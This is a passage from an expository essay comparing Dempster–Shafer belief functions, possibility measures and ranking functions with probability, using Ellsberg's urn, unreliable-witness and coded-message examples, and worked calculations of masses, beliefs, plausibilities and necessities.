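# Belief functions, possibility measures and ranking functions as replacements for probability

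## What a measure of uncertainty has to do

Probability theory represents uncertainty with numbers between 0 and 1 that add up over exclusive alternatives. A traveller who gives a train probability 0.2 of arriving early and 0.5 of arriving exactly on time must give it probability 0.7 of arriving early or on time. This rule is called additivity, and three well-developed alternatives to probability do not require it. Dempster–Shafer belief functions let part of a person's belief rest on a group of possibilities without being divided among them. Possibility measures rate a claim by the most possible way in which it could be true. Ranking functions grade disbelief in steps, usually whole numbers, with 0 for whatever a person does not disbelieve. The inventors of these theories thought that ordinary judgement contains something, usually ignorance or plain belief, that probability cannot express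 well.

### Frames, propositions and probabilities

All of these theories start from a frame, which is a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Its members are called worlds or states. For one roll of a die, the frame is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. A proposition is a subset of the frame and is true when the actual world is in it, so "the number is even" is the set {2, 4, 6}. "A and B" is the overlap of the two sets, "A or B" is their union, "not-A" is the rest of the frame, and A entails B when A is a subset of B.

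In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a world settles only what matters in the context. Someone wondering who will be the next mayor of Vienna, for example, can ignore whether the candidates are left-handed. One still has to decide how much detail to include. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, the statistician Glenn Shafer (2016) gives the example of Sherlock Holmes investigating a burglary. If the evidence suggests an inside job, Holmes needs a frame that separates insiders from outsiders, because otherwise he cannot record what the evidence suggests.

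The set-up also idealises the believer. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express one proposition, so the ideal believer never overlooks a logical equivalence. Real people often do. Probability and its rivals share this fault, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

A probability function P gives every proposition a number in accordance with three axioms:

- P(A) is never negative.
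- P(the whole frame) = 1.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B exclude each other.

With a fair die each world gets 1/6, and additivity gives P(even) = 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. Six numbers are enough to fix the probabilities of all 64 subsets of the frame. Much of the dispute about additivity is about one consequence, P(not-A) = 1 − P(A), which means that any probability a person withholds from a claim goes to its denial.

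The conditional probability of A given B is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose someone looks at the die and reports only that the number is at least 4. This rules out worlds 1, 2 and 3, and the number is even in two of the remaining three, so P(even | at least 4) = (2/6) / (3/6) = 2/3. Under the standard rule for learning, strict conditionalization, a person who becomes certain of B and of nothing stronger adopts their old probabilities conditional on B as their new probabilities. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey extended the rule to cases where the person becomes more or less confident of B without becoming certain. If a glimpse in bad light raises the probability of "at least 4" from 1/2 to 0.8, the new probability of an even number is a weighted sum, 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

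The conditional probability P(A and B)/P(B) is undefined when P(B) is 0, and a proposition that has reached probability 1 stays there whatever the person learns later. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn drew attention to this in *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning* (1988). Because people do give up beliefs, this is a problem for anyone who wants to equate believing something with giving it probability 1.

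Two propositions are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). If B has positive probability, this holds exactly when learning B does not change the probability of A. For the fair die, "even" and "at most 4" are independent because their overlap, {2, 4}, has probability 1/3, and 1/2 × 2/3 is also 1/3. "Even" and "at least 4" are not independent, since their overlap has probability 1/3 and the product is 1/4. Independence depends on the probabilities as well as the sets, so "even" and "at most 4" may well not be independent on a loaded die.

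The die is an easy case because its symmetry, and long runs of throws, indicate what the numbers should be. These numbers are chances, which are features of the die and the way people roll it. The same axioms are also used, more controversially, as rules for degrees of belief. On the traditional account, a person's degree of belief in sunshine tomorrow is the most they would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the sun shines and nothing otherwise. Shafer recalls that as a doctoral student he found the axioms convincing for frequencies and chances but not for degrees of belief.

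### An urn with 30 red balls

In *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described an urn that separates the two uses. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. If one ball is drawn at random, what number should we assign to drawing black?

The probability of red is 1/3 and the probability of "black or yellow" is 2/3, because those counts are known. There may be anything from 0 to 60 black balls, so the probability of black may be anything from 0 to 2/3. Ellsberg observed that a person with this information can rule out many distributions but has little basis for choosing among the rest, so the situation is neither complete ignorance nor ordinary risk. He used the word "ambiguity" for the quality of the information, meaning its amount, type and reliability, and how far the sources agree.

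One answer is that black has probability 1/3. Nothing favours black over yellow, so the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when the evidence does not distinguish them, gives each half of 2/3. But black then has the same probability as red for a very different reason. In *Belief and Degrees of Belief*, the philosopher Franz Huber gives the example of a person who assigns 0.5 to an Austrian wine called Schilcher being white, because they know nothing about it, and 0.5 to a coin landing heads, because they know the coin is fair.

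The answer also depends on how finely one describes the balls. If the yellow ones might be lemon or amber, treating black, lemon and amber as equally likely gives black a probability of 2/9 instead of 1/3, even though nobody has learned anything about black.

Defenders of probability have a reply to the complaint about red and black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brian Skyrms and Hannes Leitgeb with the argument that the difference between scarce and plentiful evidence lies in how stable a probability is under new information. The urn example supports this. If all 61 possible compositions are equally likely, red and black both start at 1/3. If someone then draws a ball, sees that it is black and puts it back, the probability of black on the next draw rises to about 0.45, yellow falls to about 0.22, and red stays at exactly 1/3.

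So probability preserves the distinction if the frame includes the composition of the urn. But the person must then give a precise probability to each of 61 compositions about which they know nothing, so they remain ignorant, now about which probabilities to assign to the compositions. Red and black also still have the same probability on a single draw, so a person who goes by that probability alone will value bets on them equally. Many of the people Ellsberg questioned valued them differently.

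A more cautious response is to keep all 61 probability functions as a family and state the smallest and largest values they give each proposition.

| Proposition | Smallest value | Largest value | Value by indifference between black and yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Red or black | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
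| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The smallest probabilities that functions in the family assign to each event are not additive, even though every function in the family is. The smallest probability is 0 for black and 0 for yellow, but 2/3 for "black or yellow". A belief function reproduces these bounds by committing 2/3 to the pair {black, yellow} as a whole.

The second complaint, after ignorance, concerns plain belief, which people express by saying that something is so, without giving a number. If belief is defined as probability above some threshold, say 0.98, a person can hold beliefs that cannot all be true. Huber illustrates this with a fair lottery of 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins. Each ticket has probability 0.99 of losing, so a person who follows the definition believes of every ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one of them will win. With a higher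 threshold, the same problem arises in a larger lottery. The urn example does not raise this problem, so a theory that handles the urn well may still handle the lottery badly.

### Where the alternatives came from

Non-additive degrees are older than any of the three theories, and Shafer traced them back to Jacob Bernoulli. Modern work begins with the economist G. L. S. Shackle. According to Earl and Littleboy's *Potential Surprise and Choice* (2014), he rejected the use of probabilities as weights in decisions in *Expectation in Economics* (1949). Shackle graded outcomes by potential surprise, the degree to which a person disbelieves that they will happen, and several rival outcomes could all have a surprise of zero. The statistician Arthur Dempster, in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967), started with ordinary probabilities on one space and linked each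 of its points to a set of points in a second space. This gave him upper and lower probabilities on the second space, together with a rule for combining sources of information. He wanted to draw statistical conclusions without prior probabilities, as R. A. Fisher had attempted before him. Shafer, who had attended Dempster's course at Harvard, recast the lower probabilities as degrees of belief in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), where he noted that one class of belief functions has the same mathematical structure as Shackle's potential surprise. Lotfi Zadeh introduced possibility theory in 1978, building on his own fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed it further. Spohn presented his theory in 1983 and 1988 under the name of ordinal conditional functions. He recounts in *A Survey of Ranking Theory* that Moisés Goldszmidt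 and Judea Pearl began calling them ranking functions in 1996, and that he gladly adopted the name.

### Three meanings of "replace"

These authors did not all want the same thing, and an argument that tells against one of their aims may miss the others.

One way to replace probability is to give a better account of rational belief, meaning how a person's beliefs ought to fit together and change. Spohn comes closest to this. In *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988), he complains that the theory of plain belief is in much poorer shape than the theory of probability, and sets out to raise it to the same level. But in his other paper of that year, he calls probability the best available account of inductive reasoning. Ranking functions are therefore meant to be used alongside probability, and to replace it where the question is what to believe outright.

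It can also mean summarizing evidence better. A degree attached to a claim then records how far a body of evidence supports it, and the evidence may support neither the claim nor its denial, as with black in the urn. Shafer's book takes this approach. When the psychologist Amos Tversky asked whether its rules were descriptive or normative, Shafer answered that they were neither. He regarded both belief functions and Bayesian probability as ways of assessing and combining evidence, which might or might not produce something persuasive in a particular problem. The mathematics of belief functions does not settle what the numbers mean. Lecture slides from NC State University (2022) contrast Dempster, who took the numbers roughly as bounds on probabilities, with Shafer, whose approach was quite different although the formulas are much the same.

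The most modest aim is to provide a tool for cases in which nobody can supply probabilities. Derbyshire (2026) applies potential surprise to risk analysis because an analyst has only the knowledge available at the time, which is a small part of what will turn out to be relevant. The weak point is the premise that probabilities are missing. Shackle himself applied it too broadly in an example that Ellsberg quotes. Two cricket captains roll a die to decide who bats first, Australia if it shows a one and England otherwise. Shackle held that the only meaningful answer to "Who will bat first?" is that we do not know. Ellsberg replied that most of us would say England and would offer good odds on it.

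A proof that people with non-additive betting prices can be led into a sure loss is very important for an account of rational belief, but much less so for an analyst who wants to record what the evidence supports and does not intend to bet on it.

### Five tests

Whatever the aim, a measure of uncertainty has to do more than assign degrees, as the urn shows. The first issue is additivity. If a theory does not add the degrees of "black" and "yellow" to get the degree of "black or yellow", it needs another rule and a reason for using it.

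A replacement for probability also needs a rule for conditioning, or updating on new information. For example, if a probability function gives each colour 1/3 and someone reports that the ball is not yellow, conditioning on the report raises red and black to 1/2 each. Combining reports is harder because they may conflict, as when two witnesses glimpse the ball and one thinks it was red while the other thinks it was black. With probabilities, one can condition on both reports, but only after deciding how likely each pair of reports would be for each colour of ball. Dempster proposed a rule that requires less information, which raises the question of whether that information is enough.

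A theory may rank red as more credible than black, rank the two as equally credible, or leave them unranked. This ordering affects which conclusions a person can draw from rules that have exceptions.

Finally, a measure of uncertainty has to help people choose, for instance between a prize if the ball is red and the same prize if it is black. Probability has a well-developed theory of choice, in which one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each act and takes the act with the highest total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the alternatives have no comparably developed theory, though recent work by Hanti Lin and by Spohn may partly supply one for plain belief.

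## Belief functions: probability assigned to sets

A belief function starts with numbers for sets of worlds, instead of a number for each world as in a probability function. It can therefore represent what we know about Ellsberg's urn without adding assumptions. The urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, so we put 1/3 on the set {red} and 2/3 on the set {black, yellow}. We put nothing on {black} or {yellow} alone, because we know nothing about how the 60 balls divide between the two colors.

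### Masses, belief and plausibility

These numbers form a mass function, m. It gives every subset of the frame a number that is never negative, the numbers sum to 1, and the empty set gets 0. The mass of a set is the portion of belief that goes to that set and to no smaller part of it. A focal set is a set whose mass is above zero, and the urn has two of them. Two further measures come from adding up masses:

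- Bel(A), the belief in A, is the total mass of the focal sets that lie inside A.
- Pl(A), the plausibility of A, is the total mass of the focal sets that overlap A.

A focal set that does not overlap A lies inside not-A, so Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not-A). The values for the urn are as follows.

| Proposition | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
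| Yellow | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or black | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Any colour | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Belief and plausibility here equal the smallest and largest probabilities over the 61 possible compositions of the urn.

The belief in "black" is 0 and the belief in "not black" is 1/3, so they sum to only 1/3. The missing 2/3 is the mass of {black, yellow}, which overlaps both "black" and "not black" and so lies inside neither. In general, Bel(A) + Bel(not-A) falls short of 1 by the total mass of the focal sets that overlap both A and not-A, and this is also the gap between Bel(A) and Pl(A). No focal set overlaps both "red" and "not red", so those beliefs, 1/3 and 2/3, do sum to 1, and the same belief function is as definite as a probability about red but not about black.

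If every focal set contains just one world, no focal set can lie partly inside and partly outside a proposition, so Bel is an ordinary probability function. The converse also holds. If Bel is additive, the beliefs in the single worlds sum to 1. The belief in a single world is its mass, so no mass is left for larger sets.

The vacuous belief function, at the other extreme, puts all its mass on the whole frame. It gives belief 0 and plausibility 1 to both "Schilcher is a white wine" and its denial, whereas a fair coin has mass 1/2 on heads and 1/2 on tails. Smets (2000) argues for the zeros in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*. Suppose three slips of paper carry unseen propositions, exactly one of which is true. By symmetry, each slip deserves the same degree of belief, x. Smets adds that we have no more reason to believe the truth is on the third slip than that it is on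 one of the first two, so "first or second" should also get x. But a belief function must give "first or second" at least 2x, so x is 0. The argument depends on the second premise, which a defender of probability would reject, since two slips out of three seem a better bet than one.

Anyone who has the beliefs can work back to the masses. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, gives the formula, in which |A| is the number of worlds in A:

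m(A) = the sum, over all subsets B of A, of (−1)^(|A| − |B|) × Bel(B)

The alternating signs remove the belief that A inherits from its proper subsets. For {black, yellow} the formula gives 2/3 − 0 − 0 = 2/3. For the whole frame it gives 1 − (1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3) + (1/3 + 0 + 0) = 0. The masses, beliefs and plausibilities therefore contain the same information.

The formula also works as a test, since some assignments of degrees lead to negative masses and so are not belief functions. What replaces additivity is a series of inequalities, of which the simplest is

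Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B)

Every focal set inside A or inside B is also inside "A or B", and the subtraction prevents double counting. The left side can be larger because a focal set may lie inside "A or B" without lying inside either, as {black, yellow} does. Similar inequalities hold for three or more propositions. Pearl (1990) notes in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* that a function that gives the empty set 0 and the whole frame 1 is a belief function exactly when it satisfies all of these inequalities.

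### An unreliable witness and a coded message

With the urn we could count balls, but most evidence is not like that. Shafer's method is to find a related question whose answers have known chances, and to carry those chances over to the question of interest. His simplest example appears in a reply to critics from 1992. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, imagines that a woman called Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. In his experience, witnesses like Betty are reliable 90% of the time. The question with known chances is whether Betty is reliable, and her statement connects it with the question about the tree:

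- If Betty is reliable (chance 0.9), the tree fell. This answer maps to the set {fell}.
- If she is unreliable (chance 0.1), the tree may or may not have fallen. This answer maps to the whole frame, {fell, did not fall}.

The masses are therefore 0.9 on {fell} and 0.1 on the whole frame. The belief that the tree fell is 0.9 and its plausibility is 1, while the belief that it did not fall is 0 and its plausibility is 0.1. The remaining 0.1 does not count against the tree having fallen, because an unreliable witness may be right by accident. Shafer uses the term "simple support function" for a belief function that puts some mass on one proposition and the rest on the whole frame. He traces the idea of such witnesses to George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop.

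In general, let P be the known chances and let Γ(w) be the set of worlds that remain possible if w is the answer to the background question. Then

m(A) = the total chance of the answers w with Γ(w) = A

Bel(A) = the total chance of the answers w with Γ(w) inside A

Dempster introduced this construction in 1967. The sets can be of any size. In one of Pichon's examples, an enemy will attack one of two cities or three military bases, and an ally reports that the target is either a certain city or a certain base. The communication link has a 0.1 probability of being out of order, in which case the report is worthless. The reported pair of targets therefore gets mass 0.9, and the full set of five gets 0.1. The belief that the enemy will attack the reported city is 0, although its plausibility is 1.

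A single witness gives at most two focal sets. To cover every possible mass function, Shafer's *Constructive Probability* (1981) uses a story about a coded message. Someone picks a code at random from a list, encodes a true message and sends us the result. We know the list and the chance of each code, but not which code the sender used. We decode the message with each code in turn and assign each result the chance of the code that produced it.

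Laskey's *Belief in Belief Functions* (2013, first published in 1987) gives a numerical example in which a spy tries to find out whether the enemy will attack at dawn and reports back in one of two codes.

| What the spy found | Code 1 (chance 1/3) | Code 2 (chance 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| There will be an attack | APPLE | APPLE |
| There will be no attack | CHERRY | BANANA |
| Could not tell | BANANA | CHERRY |

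The message is BANANA. Under code 2 it means "no attack", so {no attack} gets mass 2/3. Under code 1 it means that the spy could not tell, so the whole frame gets 1/3. The belief in no attack is 2/3, the belief in an attack is 0, and the plausibility of an attack is 1/3.

Both stories keep the original chances after the message has arrived, and a Bayesian would object to this. If Betty says something very unlikely, we may start to doubt that she is reliable. Shafer (2013), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the mid-1980s, sets the two approaches side by side. Fred speaks truthfully 80% of the time and carelessly the other 20%, and he says that the streets are slippery. The belief that they are slippery is 0.8. A Bayesian also needs the prior probability p that the streets are slippery and the probability q that a careless remark by Fred happens to be accurate.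 The probability that the streets are slippery, given what Fred said, is then

(0.8p + 0.2pq) / (0.8p + 0.2pq + 0.2(1 − p)(1 − q))

If p and q are both 1/2, this is 0.9. If slippery streets are rare, with p = 0.1 and q still 1/2, it drops to 0.5, and the probability that Fred was being truthful drops from 0.8 to about 0.44.

Shafer accepts that the Bayesian argument is better for someone with good evidence about p and q, since it takes more evidence into account. He thinks q is often the weaker point, because we may have no idea how often careless remarks turn out to be true. But he rejects the claim that the formula gives the correct answer even when nobody can supply p and q, because he thinks there may then be no correct probability. This defence is reasonable where we are ignorant, but it also limits the method, since someone who knows that the streets are hardly ever slippery should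 not stop at 0.8.

Laskey's objection is harder to answer. She changes code 1 so that BANANA, which already stood for "could not tell", also stands for "no attack", and she leaves code 2 alone. If BANANA arrives, it still means "no attack" under code 2 and still leaves both possibilities open under code 1, so the masses stay at 2/3 and 1/3. But a spy who has found that there will be no attack now sends BANANA under either code, instead of only under code 2. If the spy was *a* times as likely to find "no attack" as to be unable to tell, the Bayesian odds between these two outcomes after BANANA are 2*a* to 1 with the old codebook and 3*a* to 1 with the new one. The odds differ for every positive *a*, although the belief functions are identical.

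A defender can say that code 1 implies nothing about an attack in either version, and that a belief function measures only what the message implies. Shafer's own examples also give each code a single decoding, which the new code 1 lacks. But the usual defense, that information is missing, does not apply here. We can calculate from the codebook and the known chances of the codes that the chance that a spy who has found "no attack" will send BANANA rises from 2/3 to 1, and the belief function leaves this out.

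### What does a belief of 0.9 mean?

Dempster spoke of lower and upper probabilities, and many later researchers took Bel(A) to be a lower bound on the true probability of A. The mathematics seems to support this reading. Dividing the mass of each focal set among the set's members, in any proportions, produces a probability function, and Bel(A) is the smallest probability that any such division gives A. The reading suits the urn, because the urn has an actual proportion of black balls, which lies between the belief and the plausibility of black.

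The bounds reading, as it stands, fails in Fred's case. His statement gives a belief of 0.8 that the streets are slippery, but if p = 0.1 and q = 1/2, the probability that they are slippery is 0.5, below the supposed lower bound.

Shafer's own objection is that the 90% is a frequency among witnesses like Betty, who told him all sorts of things but never that a tree had fallen on his car. The link between her reliability and the tree exists only on this occasion. Imagining a long series of Bettys who report fallen trees and are right at least 90% of the time would introduce a new story unconnected with the evidence. Treating the probabilities in the family as possible degrees of belief does not help either, because Shafer sees no reason why degrees of belief should be additive when there are no frequencies behind them. He concludes that in such cases the family is only a mathematical construction.

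Enrique Ruspini tried to defend the interpretation of belief functions as bounds by building a full probability model that covers Betty's reliability, the tree and what she might say. If we start with the probability that she is reliable given that she said the tree fell, Bel is a lower bound on the probability that it fell. Shafer replied that anyone with evidence for all the probabilities in this model could calculate the probability that the tree fell and would not need a bound. He wrote "There is no P(A)" because he considered the extra probabilities fictional without such evidence.

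For Shafer, a degree of belief measures the strength of evidence against a scale of standard examples. A vivid memory that supports a claim to degree 0.9 is about as strong as a message with a 0.9 chance of meaning that the claim is true. Shafer thinks that Bayesians also compare their evidence with examples, but that their examples are games in which chance decides the truth itself. Someone using a theory of lower probabilities would compare evidence with games whose chances are only partly known. They would also make judgements about the total evidence, such as "A is more probable than B", whereas a user of belief functions breaks the evidence into independent items and judges each one separately. Shafer's comparison explains what the numbers mean without mentioning betting, but it does not show that the rules for calculating with them are right. Laskey points out that Shafer relies on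 intuition to justify these rules, while Bayesians can appeal to axioms.

Pearl translates the theory into logic. In his version, there are several sets of axioms, each with a probability of being the right one, and Bel(A) is the total probability of the sets from which A follows. He calls this the "probability of provability". A claim and its denial both have belief 0 if neither follows from any of the sets. Kerkvliet and Meester (2015), in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, take the related view that belief functions concern people's knowledge of facts and not the facts themselves.

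Pearl's translation leads him to ask why anyone would want this number. An engineer with a broken circuit wants to know the probability that a component is faulty, and has little use for the probability that it must be faulty because nothing else could explain the failure. Pearl does find some uses for the second probability, such as telling a construction manager how likely it is that shortages will leave no alternative to changing the design. Shafer answers that he turns to belief functions only when the probability of a claim given the evidence is not available. He also dislikes the word "provability" because it suggests that listening to witnesses like Betty would prove 90% of the time that a tree had fallen on his car.

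The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets defined belief functions without any reference to probability. In his transferable belief model, a mass is a portion of someone's belief, which moves to a smaller set if new information justifies the move. His example is a witness, reliable to degree 0.7, who says that a murderer is male. A Bayesian who starts with even odds on the killer's sex gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Smets stays at 0.7 because, he argues, adding the other 0.15 would make sense only if a random process had picked the killer from a population that was half male. He uses probabilities only for decisions, when he converts the masses into what he calls pignistic probabilities. Smets also allows the empty set to have positive mass, as a sign that the sources conflict or that the frame omits the truth.

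Shafer agreed that the theory can stand alone as mathematics, but he thought users still need examples with known chances to understand what a belief of 0.7 is like. This seems right, and Shafer noted that Smets also sets degrees of belief equal to frequencies when the frequencies are known. Smets was right that the common label "Dempster–Shafer theory" hides real differences. All these readings use the same masses for the urn, but they do not all support the same rule for updating on new information.

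### Families that no belief function can express

Every belief function fixes a family of probabilities, namely all those that give each proposition at least its belief. It is not true that every family comes from a belief function. Suppose that an urn contains red, black and yellow balls and that we know only that no colour makes up more than half of them. Each colour then has a probability between 0 and 1/2. Pearl, who credits the example to Norman Dalkey, points out that no belief function has these bounds, and the masses show why:

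1. The belief in each single colour must be 0, so no single colour has any mass.
2. The plausibility of red must be 1/2, so the belief in "black or yellow" must be 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.
3. The only focal set that can lie inside "black or yellow" is the pair itself, so the pair has mass 1/2.
4. The same argument gives mass 1/2 to each of the other two pairs. The three pairs then have a total mass of 3/2, but the total cannot exceed 1.

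The formula for recovering masses gives the whole frame a mass of −1/2 so that the masses total 1. A belief function's masses cannot be negative, so it can only approximate this family. The best approximation that treats the colours alike and gives no set more belief than our information supports puts 1/3 on each pair, which raises the plausibility of each colour from 1/2 to 2/3.

Pearl admits that people seldom know bounds as exact as these, so he turns to a more ordinary case. Two events each have probability 1/2, and we know nothing about how they are related, as with two fair coins that someone may have wired together. There are four worlds: both heads, only the first heads, only the second heads, and both tails. Each world may have any probability from 0 to 1/2, so no single world has any mass. But "first coin heads", "first coin tails", "second coin heads" and "second coin tails" each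 have probability exactly 1/2, and each is a pair of worlds. These four pairs would each need a mass of 1/2, for a total of 2, but masses must total 1. Pearl thinks such situations are common because people often begin by considering each part of a problem separately.

The same difficulty arises when the coins are independent. Suppose the first coin is fair and the second is independent of it but has an unknown bias. Whatever the bias, the probability that the coins match is 1/2. The pairs "match", "differ", "first coin heads" and "first coin tails" must each have mass 1/2, because each single world has a lower bound of 0, so the total is again 2. Pearl finds similar problems with conditional information, including rules such as "birds fly".

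A belief function can get all the bounds right and still lose part of what we know. Shafer gives an abstract example, which can be restated with balls that are each red, black or yellow. In one case we know that at least half the balls are red or black. In the other we know that there are at least as many black balls as yellow ones. In both cases "red or black" has a lower probability of 1/2, and every other proposition except the whole frame has a lower probability of 0. The same belief function therefore fits both, with mass 1/2 on {red, black} and 1/2 on the whole frame. But if we consider only the balls that are not red, at least half of them must be black in the second case, while in the first they may all be yellow.

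This limitation matters if Bel is a bound on probabilities, because belief functions are then too narrow and one should use families of probability measures instead. It matters less if Bel measures the strength of evidence, since it then need not reproduce every set of bounds. Shafer adds that a more general theory is harder to compute with and not always needed. But Pearl's coin example is ordinary, and a person who knows that a coin is fair would surely want to record that it matches the other coin with probability 1/2.

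A belief function can take many more numbers to specify than a probability function. With n worlds, n − 1 probabilities are enough, but a mass function may need 2^n − 2 numbers, one fewer than the number of non-empty subsets because the masses sum to 1. A die needs five probabilities but up to 62 masses, and 20 worlds need 19 probabilities but up to more than a million masses. A single piece of evidence usually needs far fewer, and Betty's testimony needs only two however large the frame is. But the number of focal sets can grow quickly when we combine many pieces of evidence by Dempster's rule. We can keep it small by allowing only nested focal sets, each inside the next. There are then at most n of them, and Pichon shows that the plausibilities of the single worlds are enough to recover every mass.

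## Possibility measures and ranking functions: judging a claim by its most plausible case

When the focal sets of a belief function are nested, the plausibilities of the individual worlds determine the whole function. Possibility theory starts from those plausibilities and calls them degrees of possibility. Ranking theory has almost the same mathematics, but its numbers measure disbelief. In both theories, a claim's degree depends only on the most plausible way it could be true.

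### The max and min rules

A possibility distribution π gives each world a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible). At least one world must get 1, because one of the worlds is the actual one. Suppose Anna knows that a parcel will arrive between Monday and Friday. Tuesday and Wednesday would not surprise her at all, Thursday would surprise her a little, and Monday and Friday would surprise her more. She might choose these degrees:

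| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The possibility of a proposition, Π(A), is the largest value of π(w) among the worlds w in A. Its necessity, N(A), is 1 − Π(not-A), so a proposition is necessary to the extent that its denial is not possible.

| Proposition | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday or Wednesday | 1 | 0.3 |
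| Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday | 1 | 0.6 |
| Before Friday | 1 | 0.8 |
| Thursday or Friday | 0.7 | 0 |

Two rules take the place of additivity:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B))

The max rule holds for any two propositions, whether or not they exclude each other. The min rule follows from it, because "A and B" is false exactly when A is false or B is false. There is no equally simple rule for Π(A and B) or N(A or B). For example, Tuesday and Wednesday are both fully possible, but the parcel cannot arrive on both days, so the possibility of "Tuesday and Wednesday" is 0. Each day alone has necessity 0, but "Tuesday or Wednesday" has necessity 0.3.

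A claim with any necessity must be fully possible. Some world has possibility 1, and it lies either in A or in not-A, so at least one of Π(A) and Π(not-A) is 1. If N(A) is above 0, then Π(not-A) is below 1, so Π(A) must be 1. If Anna leans towards A, then A is fully possible and has some necessity, and the same holds for not-A if she leans that way. If she is undecided, both are fully possible and neither has any necessity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we need both Π(A) and N(A) to describe her attitude to A, since we cannot work out how possible not-A is from Π(A) = 1.

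This restriction makes the theory a poor fit for Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, but a possibility measure cannot give red both necessity 1/3 and possibility 1/3. If red gets possibility 1 and the other two colours get 2/3 each, the necessity of red is correct, but we lose the information that its probability is at most 1/3. If black and yellow get possibility 1 and red gets 1/3, we keep that upper limit but lose the lower one.

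### Necessity as belief with nested focal sets

Anna's necessities are also the beliefs of a belief function. To find its masses, we go down the list of days from the most possible to the least, and each drop in possibility becomes the mass of the set of days above the drop:

1. From 1 to 0.7: mass 0.3 on {Tuesday, Wednesday}.
2. From 0.7 to 0.4: mass 0.3 on {Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday}.
3. From 0.4 to 0.2: mass 0.2 on {Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday}.
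4. From 0.2 to 0: mass 0.2 on the whole week.

The belief in "before Friday" is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is its necessity, and the plausibility of Thursday is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7, which is its possibility.

This works for every possibility distribution, and only belief functions with nested focal sets obey the min rule. If the focal sets form a chain, the ones inside A are the smallest ones, up to some point in the chain, and the same is true of B. The sets inside both A and B are the shorter of these two runs, so Bel(A and B) is the smaller of Bel(A) and Bel(B). If instead there are two focal sets E and F and neither contains the other, then neither lies inside their overlap. Bel(E and F) therefore leaves out the mass of E, which counts towards Bel(E), and the mass of F, which counts towards Bel(F), so it is lower than both, contrary to the min rule.

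Shafer calls belief functions of this kind "consonant". Their nested focal sets are suitable for representing evidence that all points the same way and differs only in precision, such as one message saying that the parcel will come in midweek and another saying that it will come before Friday. Evidence that divides its support between exclusive alternatives, like the counts of red and other balls in the urn, has focal sets that are not nested.

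### Order only, or numbers that mean something

On the qualitative reading of possibility theory, it does not matter whether Anna gives Thursday 0.7 or 0.6, because finding a maximum or a minimum requires only an order. She could replace 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 with 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9, or with words such as "barely", "slightly" and "quite", and every comparison of two possibilities, or of two necessities, would give the same result. Jain and Basu (2026), in *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency*, note that any totally ordered set of degrees could replace the interval from 0 to 1. This is useful when someone can rank the days by how surprising they would be but has no basis for exact degrees.

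On the quantitative reading, the sizes of the degrees of possibility matter too, so we need to know where they come from. Zadeh took them from vague words. If we learn only that Sophia is tall, the possibility that her height is 178 cm is the degree to which someone of 178 cm counts as tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people of 190 cm and 210 cm are both tall without qualification, so this method makes both heights fully possible, although 210 cm is much rarer. Jain and Basu do not treat possibility distributions as fuzzy sets, because vagueness, unlike uncertainty, concerns how far a statement is true.

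Another quantitative reading treats possibility as an upper limit on probability and necessity as a lower limit, so that N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every proposition A. We can then translate a known probability distribution into possibilities. For example, the traveller's train might have probability 0.5 of arriving on time, 0.3 of arriving late and 0.2 of arriving early. We want the lowest possibilities that respect the limits and rank the outcomes in the same order as their probabilities.

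List the outcomes from the most to the least probable. By the max rule, the possibility of "this outcome or one further down the list" is just the possibility of this outcome. It must be at least as high as the probability of the same proposition, which is the sum of the probabilities from that point down. The lowest permissible possibility is therefore this sum:

π(i) = the total probability of all outcomes that are no more probable than i

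For the train, this gives "on time" a possibility of 1, "late" 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and "early" 0.2. These are the most informative possibilities that satisfy both conditions. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001) use such an approximation in their account of objective possibility in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*. They start from a histogram and look for the most informative possibility measure that fits its probabilities.

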